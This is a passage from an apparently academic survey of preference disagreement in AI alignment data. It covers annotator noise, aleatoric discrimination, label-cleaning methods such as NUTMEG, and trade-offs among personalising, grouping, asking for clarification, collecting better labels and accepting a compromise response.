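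Developers who don't know which subgroups to look for can use repeated comparisons as a partial check. If persistent disagreement, measured by $\tau$, is close to zero, members have nearly the same preferences on those questions and no large subgroup disagrees with the rest. But the check can miss a small one. Suppose 5% of a group picks the first response 25% of the time and everyone else picks it 75% of the time. The subgroup adds only 0.0475 to $\tau$, which is about one standard error with a thousand questions and one repeat pair for each.

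### Noise that someone could have prevented

Suppose 90% of a group prefers the first response, but 30% of its labels come from annotators who clicked at random. The recorded share is then 78%. A model that predicts 78% has no excess loss on these labels, whose floor is 0.527 nats. Against the members' real preferences, the floor is 0.325 nats and the model's excess loss is 0.050, so careless collection has raised the floor and hidden some neglect.

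Some groups have less access to careful annotation than others. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate-speech datasets for African languages, reports that common crowdsourcing platforms lacked annotators for those languages, so the researchers had to recruit and train native speakers and appoint a leader for each language. A project without the money for this might still get labels, but with a higher loss floor.

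Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, distinguish limits set by the data from those set by the developer's choice of model and training method. They estimate the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on the data while keeping differences between groups within a chosen tolerance. Aleatoric discrimination is this limit, which the data impose, and epistemic discrimination is the gap between the limit and what a particular classifier achieves. Aleatoric discrimination resembles the difference in noise in Chen and colleagues' decomposition, but it also includes a fairness requirement.

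Nobody can test every possible classifier, so Wang and colleagues search over the rates at which a classifier gives each prediction for each group and true label. They repeatedly find the best combination of rates, check whether any classifier could produce it from the available inputs, and rule it out if none could. The search may stop before excluding every impossible combination, so the result is an upper estimate of the limit.

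On two standard datasets, one on income and one on reoffending, existing fairness methods came close to this estimate. Wang and colleagues then randomly erased 10%, 50% or 70% of the input values for women in the income data and African-American defendants in the reoffending data, and 10% for everyone else. They filled each gap with the most common value. As they erased more of one group's values, the estimated limit fell, and so did the accuracy of a leading fairness method.

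The researchers had caused a loss of accuracy that no training method could have restored. A limit that comes from the data can therefore still be somebody's responsibility. The experiment removed inputs instead of corrupting labels, but the same reasoning applies to careless annotation. A better model cannot remove the noise that careless annotation adds to the recorded choices, though better data collection might have prevented it.

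To find out whether this has happened, developers can collect a sample of the group's comparisons again with clearer instructions and more time. If annotators then contradict themselves less often, the original procedure caused some of the floor. Cleaning the existing labels is cheaper but riskier. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) fits a statistical model which assumes that each subgroup has one true label for every item, and that annotators either give that label or answer carelessly. The model estimates how often each person answers carelessly. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one true label for everyone.

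Training on the cleaned labels improved predictions of politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness, where Ivey and colleagues found most examples highly subjective. The method is also unsuitable for judging whether a single group is divided, because it assumes one true label. If developers entered B as one subgroup, the method would treat members who consistently disagreed with the rest as careless. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) criticises the related practice of excluding annotators who differ from their peers, because it treats diversity as error.

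### Choosing a remedy for a divided group

The disagreement term in the shortfall is the most a group could gain over its best unrestricted mix if its members got different responses. It is 1/2 in the two-type example and zero when everyone likes both responses equally.

| Option | When it fits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Personalise | Members' differences are stable and carry over to new questions | Many choices linked to each user |
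| Define finer groups | Differences follow known traits | Group labels in training and in use, with enough data for each group |
| Ask for clarification | Users can say what they want | A model that recognises when users would want different answers |
| Collect better labels | Annotators answer inconsistently or misread the task | Trained annotators and repeated comparisons |
| Accept a compromise | Everyone must get the same answer, or the other options fail | A decision about whose shortfall matters most |

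The evidence for personalisation is mixed. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the one Orlikowski and colleagues had run on ratings. They gave each user shared preference weights plus a personal adjustment, and applied the method to two datasets of real choices between chatbot responses, PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, removing the adjustments changed accuracy on new pairs by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Restricting the test to users with at least 250 comparisons didn't help.

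The method could find personal preferences when they were strong enough. Its accuracy rose from 54% to 83% after Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data. The result shows that a record of someone's past choices is not always enough to serve that person better. It doesn't prove that the real users agreed with each other, because their preferences may have been weaker or impossible for this kind of model to represent.

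Dong and colleagues compared eight methods for fitting models to individual preferences and found the largest gains where simulated users had opposite preferences. Gains were small for five human annotators who mostly agreed about summaries. With 30 to 300 comparisons from a new simulated user, the best method approached the accuracy of a model trained on all of that user's data. However, personalization lowered models' scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. Developers would also have to store each user's choices, which can reveal sensitive information.

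Finer groups need less data from each person, but the total still grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations, so 100,000 comparisons would average 98 per combination. GLHF avoids learning every combination separately, and the number of groups has little effect on its error, but the size of each group still matters. Reaching the same error for a group with 1% of the users as for the whole population takes about 100 times as many users in total.

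Cleaning labels also takes more labels per item when a subgroup is small. In Ivey and colleagues' simulations, five labels per item were enough to recover a subgroup's true labels 92% of the time when it made up 30% of the annotators, but a subgroup that made up 10% needed more than 15. With five randomly chosen annotators per item, about 59% of items would have no label from the smaller subgroup. Recruiting more of its members would be more efficient than collecting more labels from everyone.

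Finer groups also require personal data, and a rare combination of traits can identify an individual. People may get nothing in return for this information, since *When Personalization Harms* (2022) shows that models using group attributes can fail to improve performance for some of the groups that supply them. Developers should therefore check that each group benefits before they continue to collect its data. A finer group can still hide a minority within it. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation of its method, which trains on each subgroup's most common answer.

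Developers can instead infer groups from people's choices. *MiCRo* (2025) does so without group labels, but the developer must choose the number of groups. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) warns that learning each user's preferences first, then grouping similar users, is unreliable when each person supplies little data. Its method learns the groups and their preferences together, so users in a group share data. This avoids asking for demographic details, though developers still need to know which choices came from the same person.

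Asking the user for clarification can avoid the need to store a profile. In the two-type example, a question that reveals the user's type raises welfare from 1/2 to 1, and one that identifies it correctly 80% of the time raises welfare to 0.8. Asking is worthwhile only if the gain outweighs the user's effort in answering. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends choosing questions so that a few answers identify the user's preferences. Asking works well for unclear prompts and for preferences that people can easily state, such as the length of an answer. It is less useful when people don't know what they want until they see it.

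**Better labels** mostly require money and time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, reports hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on education and country. Its annotators went through a training phase and were told to give their own opinions instead of judging against a rubric. If a comparison took five minutes, two labels on each of 1,000 pairs would cost about $4,700 to $15,000 at those rates. *CARE* (2025) gave native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese detailed guidelines for judging culturally relevant answers, and their judgements correlated highly. However, strict guidelines can also hide real differences in preference.

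A product that must give everyone the same answer has to compromise, but developers can still set a minimum level of service for each subgroup. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies whose preferences to collect and proves that, if a set of minimum levels is achievable, some weighting of the groups has an optimum that meets them all. That optimum also has the highest average utility of the options that meet them. The right weights depend on the case, and the same weights can have other optima that miss the minimums.

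A compromise response can serve a group better or worse than a mix of favourites. Suppose the two-type example has a third response that both types value at 0.6. Giving it to everyone yields more welfare than the 1/2 from mixing the other two. If both types value it at 0.4, the mix is better. When users always choose the response they value more, every comparison splits evenly in both cases, so developers would need ratings to tell which policy is better.
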